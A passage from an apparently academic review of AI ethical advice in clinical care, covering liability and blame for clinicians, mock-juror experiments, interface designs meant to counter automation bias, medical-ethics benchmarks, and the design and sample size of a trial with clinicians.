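Byrnes and Robinson note that other considerations sometimes outweigh a patient's autonomy, because the patient's capacity is diminished or because serious and irreversible harm is very likely. The 17-year-old is a hard case partly because he was a minor, though a mature one. They also describe an elderly woman with advanced dementia and cancer, for whom chemotherapy would probably bring a small or moderate benefit but considerably reduce her quality of life. If she had said years earlier that she would never want this, her view should normally outweigh both the team's and the AI's. If she had said nothing relevant, someone else would have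 to judge, and whether the team should defer to the AI would matter again.

A doctor also can't rely on patients' wishes to decide who gets a scarce resource. If two patients want the last bed, she needs a reason she could give to the one who doesn't get it.

### Who takes the blame?

Suppose the AI recommends the wrong patient, the doctor agrees, and the patient who is turned away dies. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the doctor's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

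In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) describe a medical case that fits this idea, although they don't use the term. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. As the department's guideline requires, she consults an AI that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. It gives a 76% chance of condition A, which fits the symptoms, so she starts the treatment for A. But the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is very risky.

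Under ordinary negligence principles, the doctor is at fault if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly. But her employer told her to use and trust the system, and gave her little time to question it. Holm and colleagues argue that clinicians who over-rely on AI in these conditions are mostly not negligent, though a clinician who accepts obviously flawed advice could be.

The less control a clinician has, the more she is a crumple zone. The Imperial doctors could stop an unsafe dose before anyone gave it, so it would be fair to hold them partly responsible for letting one through. A physician in Utah who reviews a tenth of an AI's prescriptions each month has almost no control over the rest. Byrnes and Robinson argue more generally that responsibility partly depends on authority. If a hospital requires staff to follow an AI's ethical advice, it can't fairly blame them for doing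 so.

Doctors tend to expect to be blamed. One physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that most legal experts also hold the human professional responsible for the final decision. Lay people may hold more parties responsible. In the drone experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, participants held the AI less responsible than a human expert and assigned some responsibility to its programmers and sellers.

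An opinion article from September 2026, cited by Sánchez, reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received referrals about misuse of AI. It is too early to know how these cases will end, so the best evidence about how people would judge them comes from experiments.

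### Do people blame doctors for overruling an AI?

Some legal scholars had predicted that the law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020 they surveyed a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed responses from 1,356. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

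In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors are relevant because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of lay people. The table shows the average ratings.

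| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised standard dose, doctor accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Advised standard dose, doctor rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Advised nonstandard dose, doctor accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Advised nonstandard dose, doctor rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

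(Tacconelli and colleagues print the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

The doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in every group. In 2020 the Americans rated a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice slightly lower than one who accepted it, even though rejecting it meant giving the standard dose. In the later samples there was no significant difference between the two.

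The AI's effect is clearer among doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, Americans rated the standard dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it. The gap was the same for the nonstandard dose. The AI's support therefore affected ratings more than whether the dose was standard, which made a difference of only 0.68 points.

The American pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but by 2023 the AI's support added only 0.42 points to either dose, about a third as much as before. Attitudes may have changed less than this drop suggests, because the two studies recruited people through different survey companies. Among German adults, the AI's support added 0.30 points to the standard dose and almost nothing to the nonstandard one.

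Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German doctors, like the other groups, cared about both the AI's advice and standard care. The evidence for this is weak, because the type of dose had no significant effect on the doctors' ratings. A simpler explanation, that the doctors preferred colleagues who followed the AI, fits the results equally well. With 248 doctors, the study is too small to show which explanation is right.

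The ratings also differ from court verdicts because participants heard no opposing experts and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Both studies used the same cancer scenario. The German doctors worked at four academic hospitals and may lack the experience of court-appointed experts. The studies asked only about the doctor, so they can't show whether people would rather have blamed the hospital or the developer. A doctor may reduce her share of the blame by agreeing with the AI and still take blame that belongs to others.

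Neither experiment involved advice on a moral question. A jury might be much less forgiving if a doctor overrode a competent patient's refusal on an AI's advice.

### Deferring for legal protection

If agreeing with an AI makes a doctor safer in court, she may follow advice she believes is wrong. Suppose she thinks her own choice of treatment has a 10% chance of causing serious harm and the AI's has a 12% chance. If harm occurs, she expects a 50% chance of being held liable for it after overruling the AI, but a 30% chance after following it.

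- Own choice: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% risk of liability
- AI's choice: 0.12 × 0.30 = 3.6% risk of liability

The AI's treatment is worse for the patient but safer for the doctor, and it would remain safer for her until its risk of harm reached about 17%. She has read the evidence correctly and doesn't overestimate the AI, so this isn't automation bias, and training her to check its advice more carefully wouldn't help. Tobia and colleagues say that a large enough risk to the patient should outweigh the legal incentive, but that depends on how the doctor weighs the patient's risk against her own.

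Jovchevski and colleagues give two examples of deference that comes from institutions instead of bias. In a Canadian survey, many judges and lawyers didn't think software that predicts reoffending was especially reliable, but still preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences.

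There is less evidence that legal fears make clinicians follow medical AI. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 professionals worried about the legal implications of rejecting an AI's recommendation, while 2 thought AI tools could help them document and defend their decisions. Doctors interviewed about psychiatric AI were also wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the software's. *Why care resists coding* cites Grote and Berens's argument that clinicians may rely on AI to avoid liability, not because they are confident in it. These sources show that some professionals worry about legal risk, but not that the worry changes how they treat patients.

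The incentive could also work in the other direction. Sánchez points out that doctors may be liable for following a wrong recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one. Their behaviour will depend on which they fear more, and few will have read the experiments with mock jurors. Researchers could test the effect of legal protection by giving clinicians the same poor advice and telling only half of them that following it would protect them in court.

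The pressure to agree with an AI can be ethical as well as legal. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, suggests that once clinicians regard an AI as the expert, they may feel ethically obliged to act on its advice. This is close to Enoch's argument, and it is reasonable if the AI is more accurate. But it would be a mistake to extend that obligation to the AI's moral advice just because the AI is good at recognising melanomas.

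Holm and colleagues favour no-fault compensation, under which injured patients receive money without having to prove negligence. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, and patients whose injuries it covers can't sue for damages. No-fault compensation would remove much of the legal incentive to agree with an AI, though a doctor might still fear for her reputation or licence. Critics object that such schemes cost more and weaken the deterrent against careless treatment.

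Accountability can also make people more careful, depending on what they have to answer for. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka's group in which people made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Holding them accountable for a different part of the task, keeping a target on track, didn't reduce these errors. A hospital that asked doctors to justify only their disagreements with the AI would hold them accountable for the wrong thing.

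## Which ways of presenting advice make clinicians check it?

A hospital can also change how the software presents its advice. The software can flag or withhold doubtful advice, explain its advice, show it only after the clinician has decided, or ask questions instead of advising. Each of these methods helps only if it leads clinicians to reject more bad advice without an equal increase in the good advice they reject. Researchers have tried most of these methods with advice about diagnoses and drug doses, but not with moral advice to clinicians.

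### Warnings about particular recommendations

A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't tell a doctor which recommendation to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a team at Lahore University of Management Sciences that includes Ihsan Ayyub Qazi designed a randomised trial of a more specific warning. Doctors diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contain planted errors. Half of the doctors also see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, along with a traffic-light rating that software produces for each recommendation.

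1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state how confident they are in ChatGPT's recommendation.
2. The software averages their answers.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and it recommends a wrong diagnosis. Two of the models are 99% and 98% confident in it, while the third has detected the error and is only 76% confident. The average is 91%, so the light is orange. It would also be orange for a correct diagnosis that all three models rated at 99%, so the doctor couldn't tell the two cases apart.

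The trial's registry record gives the design but no results, so it isn't evidence that the lights work. The design improves on the earlier trial in Pakistan because both groups get the same errors, so any difference between them should come from the warnings. The trial can't separate the effects of the lights and the accuracy figure, since the same doctors see both.

Planted errors needn't be mistakes that a language model would make, so they may also be unusually easy for the three models to catch. Other models are more likely to share ChatGPT's real errors, and one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, appears to be the same model that gives the advice. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded the answers of others, it overrated the models less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

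Consulting more models doesn't necessarily make advice more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. So a doctor might learn more from seeing that one model gave a different answer, and why, than from seeing only the majority's answer.

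Models' stated confidence may be a poor guide to their accuracy too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared a small OpenAI model's stated confidence with its accuracy on 39 hard science questions. The correlation was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. Newer models may do better, and judging another model's answer is a different task, but a hospital would need to check that confidence tracks accuracy before relying on the colours.

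On a moral question, it isn't clear what the rating would mean. "90% confident that B should get the bed" could mean that the model would nearly always give this answer, that most doctors would agree, or that the recommendation follows the hospital's rules. Only the last two would be useful to the doctor. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested were just as consistent on dilemmas that divided doctors, so a rating based on consistency could be green even when doctors are evenly divided.

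The three models could also share a moral error. If a hospital happened to choose three that gave little weight to autonomy, they might all recommend overriding a patient's refusal with high confidence, and the light would reassure the doctor when she needed a warning. Choosing models with different priorities would reduce this risk. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between how much priorities varied among models and among doctors, so hospitals have some variety to choose from. But they point out that deciding which models get a vote is itself a value judgment.

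Splitting the rating up would probably be better. The software could show the uncertainty in the survival estimates, report how many doctors on a panel chose each option, and give a separate warning when a recommendation conflicts with the law or the patient's recorded wishes. A doctor who reads "13 of 25 doctors chose this" learns that the question is open, which an orange light doesn't show. Nobody appears to have tested such a display with clinicians.

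### Withholding doubtful advice

If the software can detect that its advice may be wrong, it could withhold that advice. Researchers call this selective prediction, and they usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians.

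The clinicians treated patients with acute respiratory failure, which is usually caused by COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), heart failure or pneumonia. Some patients have more than one cause, and each needs its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, but for about half the clinicians it replaced doubtful scores with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the doubtful predictions, most of which were wrong.

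| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians who got no prediction still missed about as many needed treatments as those who saw a mostly wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

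The overall benefit is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared each AI group with the cases handled without AI, but didn't report a statistical test between the two AI groups, so the gain from 50% to 55% could partly be chance. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have caused some of the later errors.

The clinicians had no obvious reason to take the message as a "no", because before starting they had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But suppose the screen gives heart failure a score of 85 and COPD a score of 10, and defers on pneumonia. The doctor sees one likely cause and may stop looking for another. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a missing score to mean a missing diagnosis, or that the causes with scores come to mind more easily. Either way, a doctor who then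 fails to give antibiotics makes an omission error.

Familiarity with decision aids might help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

A system used in a hospital would probably do worse than this one. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A hospital system would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

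Withholding moral advice leaves the decision to the clinician, but it could have the same effect as the missing pneumonia score. If a screen gives patient B's odds of survival and defers on whether he would want intensive care, the doctor might decide on the odds and never ask him. It may be safer for the screen to give the doctor a task instead, such as "B's wishes are not on record. Ask him or his family before deciding." Withholding everything might also be safer than withholding a part. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

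### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician judge whether the AI's reasons are good. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 86 intensive care doctors, who each chose doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure-raising drug for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given, an AI's recommended doses, or an AI's recommended doses with a list of the factors that had most influenced the recommendation.

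Compared with the doses doctors chose for the same patients without advice, the AI's advice changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml with it, so the explanation didn't increase the AI's influence. The doctors rated the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and some said that the listed factors made no physiological sense. How useful a doctor found the explanations didn't predict how closely the doctor followed the advice, which is a good reason not to choose a display based on clinicians' preferences.

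This experiment can't show whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. Where researchers do know the right answer, the results are mostly disappointing. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations still raised their overall scores by 2 to 4 points, because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

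*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in poor ones, though they occasionally led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were less swayed by wrong advice.

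A likely reason for the mixed results is that many explanations are hard to check. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants in total found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. The explanation "Age contributed 12% to this score" gives a doctor nothing to check, but she can easily check "This patient refused intensive care in a letter of 3 May" if she can open the letter with one click.

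The same distinction applies to moral advice. A doctor can't check a claim that fairness outweighs autonomy in a particular case. Adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice about the footbridge dilemma made no significant difference to how many people followed it. But moral arguments usually rest on facts too. If the software advises that continuing treatment would be cruel because the patient is in constant pain, the doctor can find out whether he is. Listing the factual claims separately, with a source for each, would at least make those claims easy to check.

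### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking and makes a person analyse the problem. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI, for example by requiring a doctor to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. With a decision aid, the usual version makes the clinician record a judgment before the advice appears. Other versions delay the advice or show it only on request.

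*AI Watchdog* describes forcing functions as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which such methods reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. This is worrying for moral advice, because judging whether a patient is dangerous often leads to a decision about his freedom.

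*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A doctor who has to type in a judgment forty times a day may start entering them without thinking.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also make clinicians ignore good advice. Küper's dermatologists all decided first. They gave up few right answers, but when the AI was right, they corrected only a tenth of their wrong ones. Whether a hospital should have its doctors decide first depends on how accurate the AI is compared with them.

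Whether the AI or the clinician answers first can affect the AI's answer as well as the clinician's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared an AI that gave its opinion before the clinician with one that gave it afterwards. In a sample of 58 cases, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. A clinician who decides first may therefore see her own opinion repeated and take it for confirmation. The obvious remedy is to keep her answer from the AI until it has given its own.

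Patients seem to like doctors to form an independent view before looking at an AI's output. In experiments with imagined consultations, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor worked in this order. Some said it protected the final decision from the AI's mistakes.

Deciding before reading the AI's advice suits moral questions in one respect, because it doesn't require a right answer. It may also work, since people in Wolff's experiment who had already taken a side on the footbridge dilemma rarely changed it. But deciding first would protect bad moral judgments too. A doctor who undervalues the lives of disabled patients would commit to a prejudiced decision and then defend it against correct advice. She might do better to write down what she knows about the patient's wishes and what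 she thinks matters most, and leave the decision open until she has read the advice. This is only a suggestion, and it may be less effective, because deciding first may work only when people commit to a decision.

### Questions and counter-evidence

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when a clinician uses a decision aid, a second system should ask her questions about her decision before she makes it, instead of giving her more advice. Its example is a 40-year-old man who had suffered from back pain for over a year. A decision aid put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sent him to a pain-management programme, which didn't cure the pain. A physiotherapist there suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation he had no symptoms.

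The clues available from the start were that the patient's pain spread to his legs when he walked, eased when he rested, and was worse going downhill than uphill. A reflection machine would look for the weakest evidence for the surgeon's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any missing test that could change the answer. It might then have generated the question, "What would explain leg pain that goes away with rest?"

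Haselager and colleagues chose this story knowing how it ended. For every patient like this one, the machine might raise doubts about many others whom the surgeon had sent to the right place, and some of them would get needless scans. When Haselager and colleagues wrote the paper, the back-pain version was hypothetical, although a basic technical demonstration of a reflection machine existed. Fischer and colleagues have since listed types of question such a machine could ask, including ones about assumptions, reasons and alternatives. They discussed the list with five researchers but haven't tested whether the questions improve decisions.

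Jovchevski and colleagues favour both reflection machines and defeaters, which are built-in signals that the advice may be wrong. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the advice, such as "the estimate for A uses yesterday's blood pressure". A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as "B's chart contains a signed refusal of intensive care". Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better against automation bias because they put the contrary evidence in front of the clinician. That would help a doctor who never opens the chart. But a doctor who reads the refusal and assumes the software has already accounted for it might still follow the recommendation, unless the defeater also indicated that the software hadn't.

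A few studies have tested similar ideas. Fischer and colleagues cite one in which software showed physicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis without recommending one. The physicians valued the chance to reflect, but the software did little for their accuracy. It also made them more confident in their final decisions, which is not obviously an improvement when accuracy hardly changes. Another study turned explanations into questions, changing "the patient has the flu because of a headache" to "if the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?". People got better at judging whether the reasoning was valid.

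Both kinds of tool take time, so Jovchevski and colleagues don't recommend reflection machines where people must decide within seconds. They also accept that clinicians may start clicking through the questions without thinking, and that too many defeaters could overwhelm them. They suggest hard-to-predict follow-up questions that respond to what clinicians write, which might keep their attention but would take even longer.

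One argument for reflection machines is that people are less likely to defer to them because they ask questions instead of stating facts. This seems too optimistic. "Have you considered that he is 84?" is a question, but it suggests that the patient's age should count against him. A hospital would need to check a machine's questions for bias as carefully as it would check recommendations.

Even so, questions seem to suit moral decisions better than any other method here, because they don't need an agreed answer and can direct the doctor to the person who has the relevant information. "What has B said about living with a disability?" is useful whether or not anyone knows how to rank the patients. So is "Would you decide the same way if he were 40?", which could expose a prejudice the doctor would rather not act on. The AI can ask the first question without any information about B's views,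 but it would have to guess those views to recommend a treatment.

Presenting arguments for both sides could help when the question is open, such as which of two willing patients with similar odds should get the bed. The arguments would have to be more balanced than those language models write by default. The models Chandak and colleagues tested seemed to write more about the values that favoured their own choice. Asking the model for each case separately, before it picks a side, might correct this.

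Presenting both sides would be a mistake when the law or the patient has already settled the matter. If B has competently refused intensive care, a list of reasons for and against respecting his refusal would make overriding it look like a reasonable option. The software should just tell the doctor that he has refused and show her his signed refusal.

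## What should be measured before an AI's ethical advice is used in care?

The moral effect of an AI's ethical advice depends on both what the AI advises and what clinicians do with the advice. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, can be used to measure what an AI advises, and several now cover medical ethics. A hospital that wants an AI to give ethical advice would probably look at its benchmark scores first, but only a study of clinicians can measure what they do with the advice.

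### What the benchmarks score

Some benchmarks score an AI's answers and others score its reasoning. *PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores both. The AI answers 2,182 multiple-choice questions based on ethics textbooks and gets a mark for each correct answer. It also responds to 1,466 cases from the *AMA Journal of Ethics* in which doctors could defend more than one option. For each case, experts approved a list of three to eight considerations that a good response should raise. A second language model gives full credit for each consideration the response covers and half credit for each one it partly covers.

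OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 74.4% on the questions and 80.7% on the cases. But most models did worse on the cases than on the questions, so answering questions about the principles correctly didn't guarantee applying them well.

Grading moral reasoning is hard even for people. Three clinical experts graded 480 responses, and their agreement was only 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The grading model's agreement with the experts' average was 0.71, which Hong and colleagues take as slightly better than human consistency. But this comparison favors the model, because an average of three experts is steadier than any one of them. A fourth expert would probably also have agreed more closely with the average than with a single expert. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that the grading model may mistake fluent writing for good reasoning, and clinicians could make the same mistake.

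Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, score only the reasoning. Ten open-source models responded to 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 questions from an older benchmark. The other nine models scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of 12 criteria, such as whether it identified potential harms and whether it considered people's differing preferences. Yang and colleagues used nine judges because a single model tends to score according to its own preferences, though averaging can't remove a preference that all nine share. None of the criteria assesses whether the decision is correct, so two responses could both get full marks while recommending opposite actions.

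The scores also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. When Yang and colleagues added the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, eight of the ten models got their best scores on the dilemmas, but one, Llama-3-8B, fell from 1.57 to 1.25 out of 2. A hospital should therefore test a model with the exact instructions it will use. Some of the gains may be superficial. The guidance stresses autonomy and fair access, and scores for autonomy and justice changed most, so the models may just have mentioned those values more often.

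Benchmarks also make the moral problem easy to find. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier tests and found that they relied too much on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and did too little to test whether a model recognises that it needs more information. In a hospital, the important fact may be in a nurse's note that nobody has connected with the decision. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a 2026 *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities argues that current tests do not prove moral competence.

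### A trial with clinicians

A trial could use a case in which a competent patient with kidney failure refuses dialysis and his daughter begs the team to start it anyway.

1. Each clinician reads the case alone, decides whether to start dialysis, and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly she favours starting it.
2. A computer randomly assigns her to receive no advice, sound advice (respect the refusal and offer palliative care) or unsound advice (start dialysis for the daughter's sake).
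3. She decides and rates the case again, and lists the considerations that mattered to her.
4. After the last case, she judges several new ones without any advice.

The trial needs a group without advice because some people change their minds on a second look anyway. If 5% of clinicians abandon a sound first decision without advice and 15% do so after unsound advice, the advice accounts for about 10 of those 15 percentage points. The Pakistani trial with planted diagnostic errors had no such group.

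If every recommendation in the unsound group were bad, clinicians might soon stop trusting the AI. Both groups with advice should therefore get some extra cases in which the advice is sound. The unsound recommendations should preferably come from a real AI, since invented errors may be easier to spot.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Right switching | Share of clinicians who drop an unsound first decision after sound advice |
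| Wrong switching | Share who drop a sound first decision after unsound advice |
| Weight on advice | How far the 0–100 rating moves towards a rating given by the AI |
| Missed issues | Share who don't mention a problem that the AI leaves out |
| Effects by patient group | The same outcomes when only the patient's age, race or disability differs |
| Later decisions | Decisions on new cases without the AI |

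To test whether the advice makes clinicians miss issues, the researchers could add to the chart that the patient speaks little English and had no interpreter when he refused. He may not have understood the choice, but the AI's advice doesn't mention this. If 60% of clinicians without the advice raise the problem and 40% of those with it do, the advice probably drew their attention away from it.

This part of the trial needs clinicians who see the advice straight away, because someone who has studied the case alone may have noticed the missing interpreter. Deciding first may also protect clinicians from bad advice in general, as it seemed to protect people in the footbridge dilemma. If a hospital plans to show advice from the start, a trial where everyone decides first could make the AI look safer than it will be. Researchers can't record whether clinicians who see the advice immediately change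 their minds, but they can compare those clinicians' final decisions with those of the group without advice.

The later decisions matter because an AI can influence people even when it isn't advising them. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay people classify diseases with an AI, and observed that repeated use could affect the estimates they gave before seeing its next advice. Late in a trial, the judgments participants make before seeing advice may therefore no longer be independent of the AI. Comparing them with the judgments of the group without advice would show any drift. Researchers running the trial could repeat the test after two weeks, and then tell participants which advice was unsound.

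A hospital can estimate the AI's overall effect by combining the trial's results with a measure of how often the AI's advice is unsound. Suppose 80% of clinicians' decisions are sound without advice, 88% after sound advice and 70% after unsound advice. If 5% of the AI's recommendations are unsound, the overall share of sound decisions with the AI is 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 70 = 87.1%. Suppose a rival AI gives unsound advice only 3% of the time, but argues for it so persuasively that only 40% of decisions are then sound. Its overall share is 0.97 × 88 + 0.03 × 40 = 86.6%, which is slightly lower despite its better benchmark score.

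### Cases with no answer key

Researchers need a standard to judge whether a switch was right or wrong, so they should sort the cases before the trial starts. *MedEthicEval* (2025), a benchmark based on Chinese medical ethics, separates blatant violations from real dilemmas. Researchers can measure error where the law, a guideline or the patient's known wishes settle a case. Written rules can supply many such cases. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), for example, uses 986 questions derived from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics, though some of the answers may be wrong under another country's law.

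In contested cases there is no sound or unsound advice to compare, so the AI could recommend one option to half of the clinicians and the opposite to the other half. Researchers could then measure two things without deciding which option is right.

One measure is how closely clinicians' decisions follow the patient's wishes. Some clinicians could read that the patient would accept almost any burden for more time, and others that he mainly wants to go home. Suppose that without the AI, clinicians choose aggressive treatment 50 percentage points more often when he wants more time. If the gap shrinks to 20 points with the AI, its advice has made them less responsive to what the patient wants.

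Studies should also measure whether the advice makes doctors' decisions less varied. The doctors studied by Chandak and colleagues often disagreed, while each model mostly repeated one answer. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case, two doctors chosen at random will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). If the AI's advice shifts the split to 90 to 10, they will disagree only 18% of the time, and a second opinion will be less useful to the patient. Losing variety can be good if the AI has pointed out a fact that many doctors missed. But if doctors converge on whichever option the AI recommends, the advice is probably replacing their judgment more than informing it.

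A critic could object that these measures build in the evaluators' values, because someone has to choose which cases count as settled and by what standard. Measuring fidelity to the patient's wishes favours autonomy, though some patients expect their families to decide. Treating a loss of variety in doctors' judgments as a drawback assumes that their disagreement is worth keeping, and a patient whose doctor has unusual views might not agree.

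The objection is correct, but every evaluation has this problem, and skipping the evaluation would leave the AI's own values unexamined. Evaluators can publish their standard and every decision in the trial, so that anyone who prefers another standard can rescore it. If the advice does harm under several standards, the choice between them matters less. Evaluators can also measure influence without assuming that either option is right, by using weight on advice and the effect of a randomly chosen recommendation. The final decision to use the AI still depends on values, because someone must judge which errors are worst, and the developer shouldn't make that judgment alone.

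### How many clinicians are needed

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall from 80% sound decisions without advice to 70% after unsound advice. By the usual convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which gives the 1.96 and 0.84 in this formula for the number of decisions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

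The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but a clinician who defers to the AI once is more likely to do so again. If each clinician judges six cases and the correlation between one clinician's decisions is 0.1, the researchers must multiply 290 by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5. They need about 435 decisions from 73 clinicians in each group, or 219 clinicians for all three groups.

| Cases per clinician | Decisions per group | Clinicians per group |
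|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 6 | 435 | 73 |
| 12 | 609 | 51 |
| 24 | 957 | 40 |

Increasing the cases per clinician from one to six greatly reduces the number of clinicians to recruit, but increasing them from 12 to 24 reduces it only a little and doubles each clinician's work. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it. If the correlation were 0.3, a study with six cases per clinician would need 121 clinicians in each group.

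The planned sample in the registration for the Pakistani trial, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), was only 25 doctors per group, with six cases each. The sample was small partly because graders gave each case a percentage score, which carries more information than a yes-or-no decision. But the registration also lists no clustering, although each doctor contributed six scores. The researchers may have accounted for this in their analysis plan, which isn't public.

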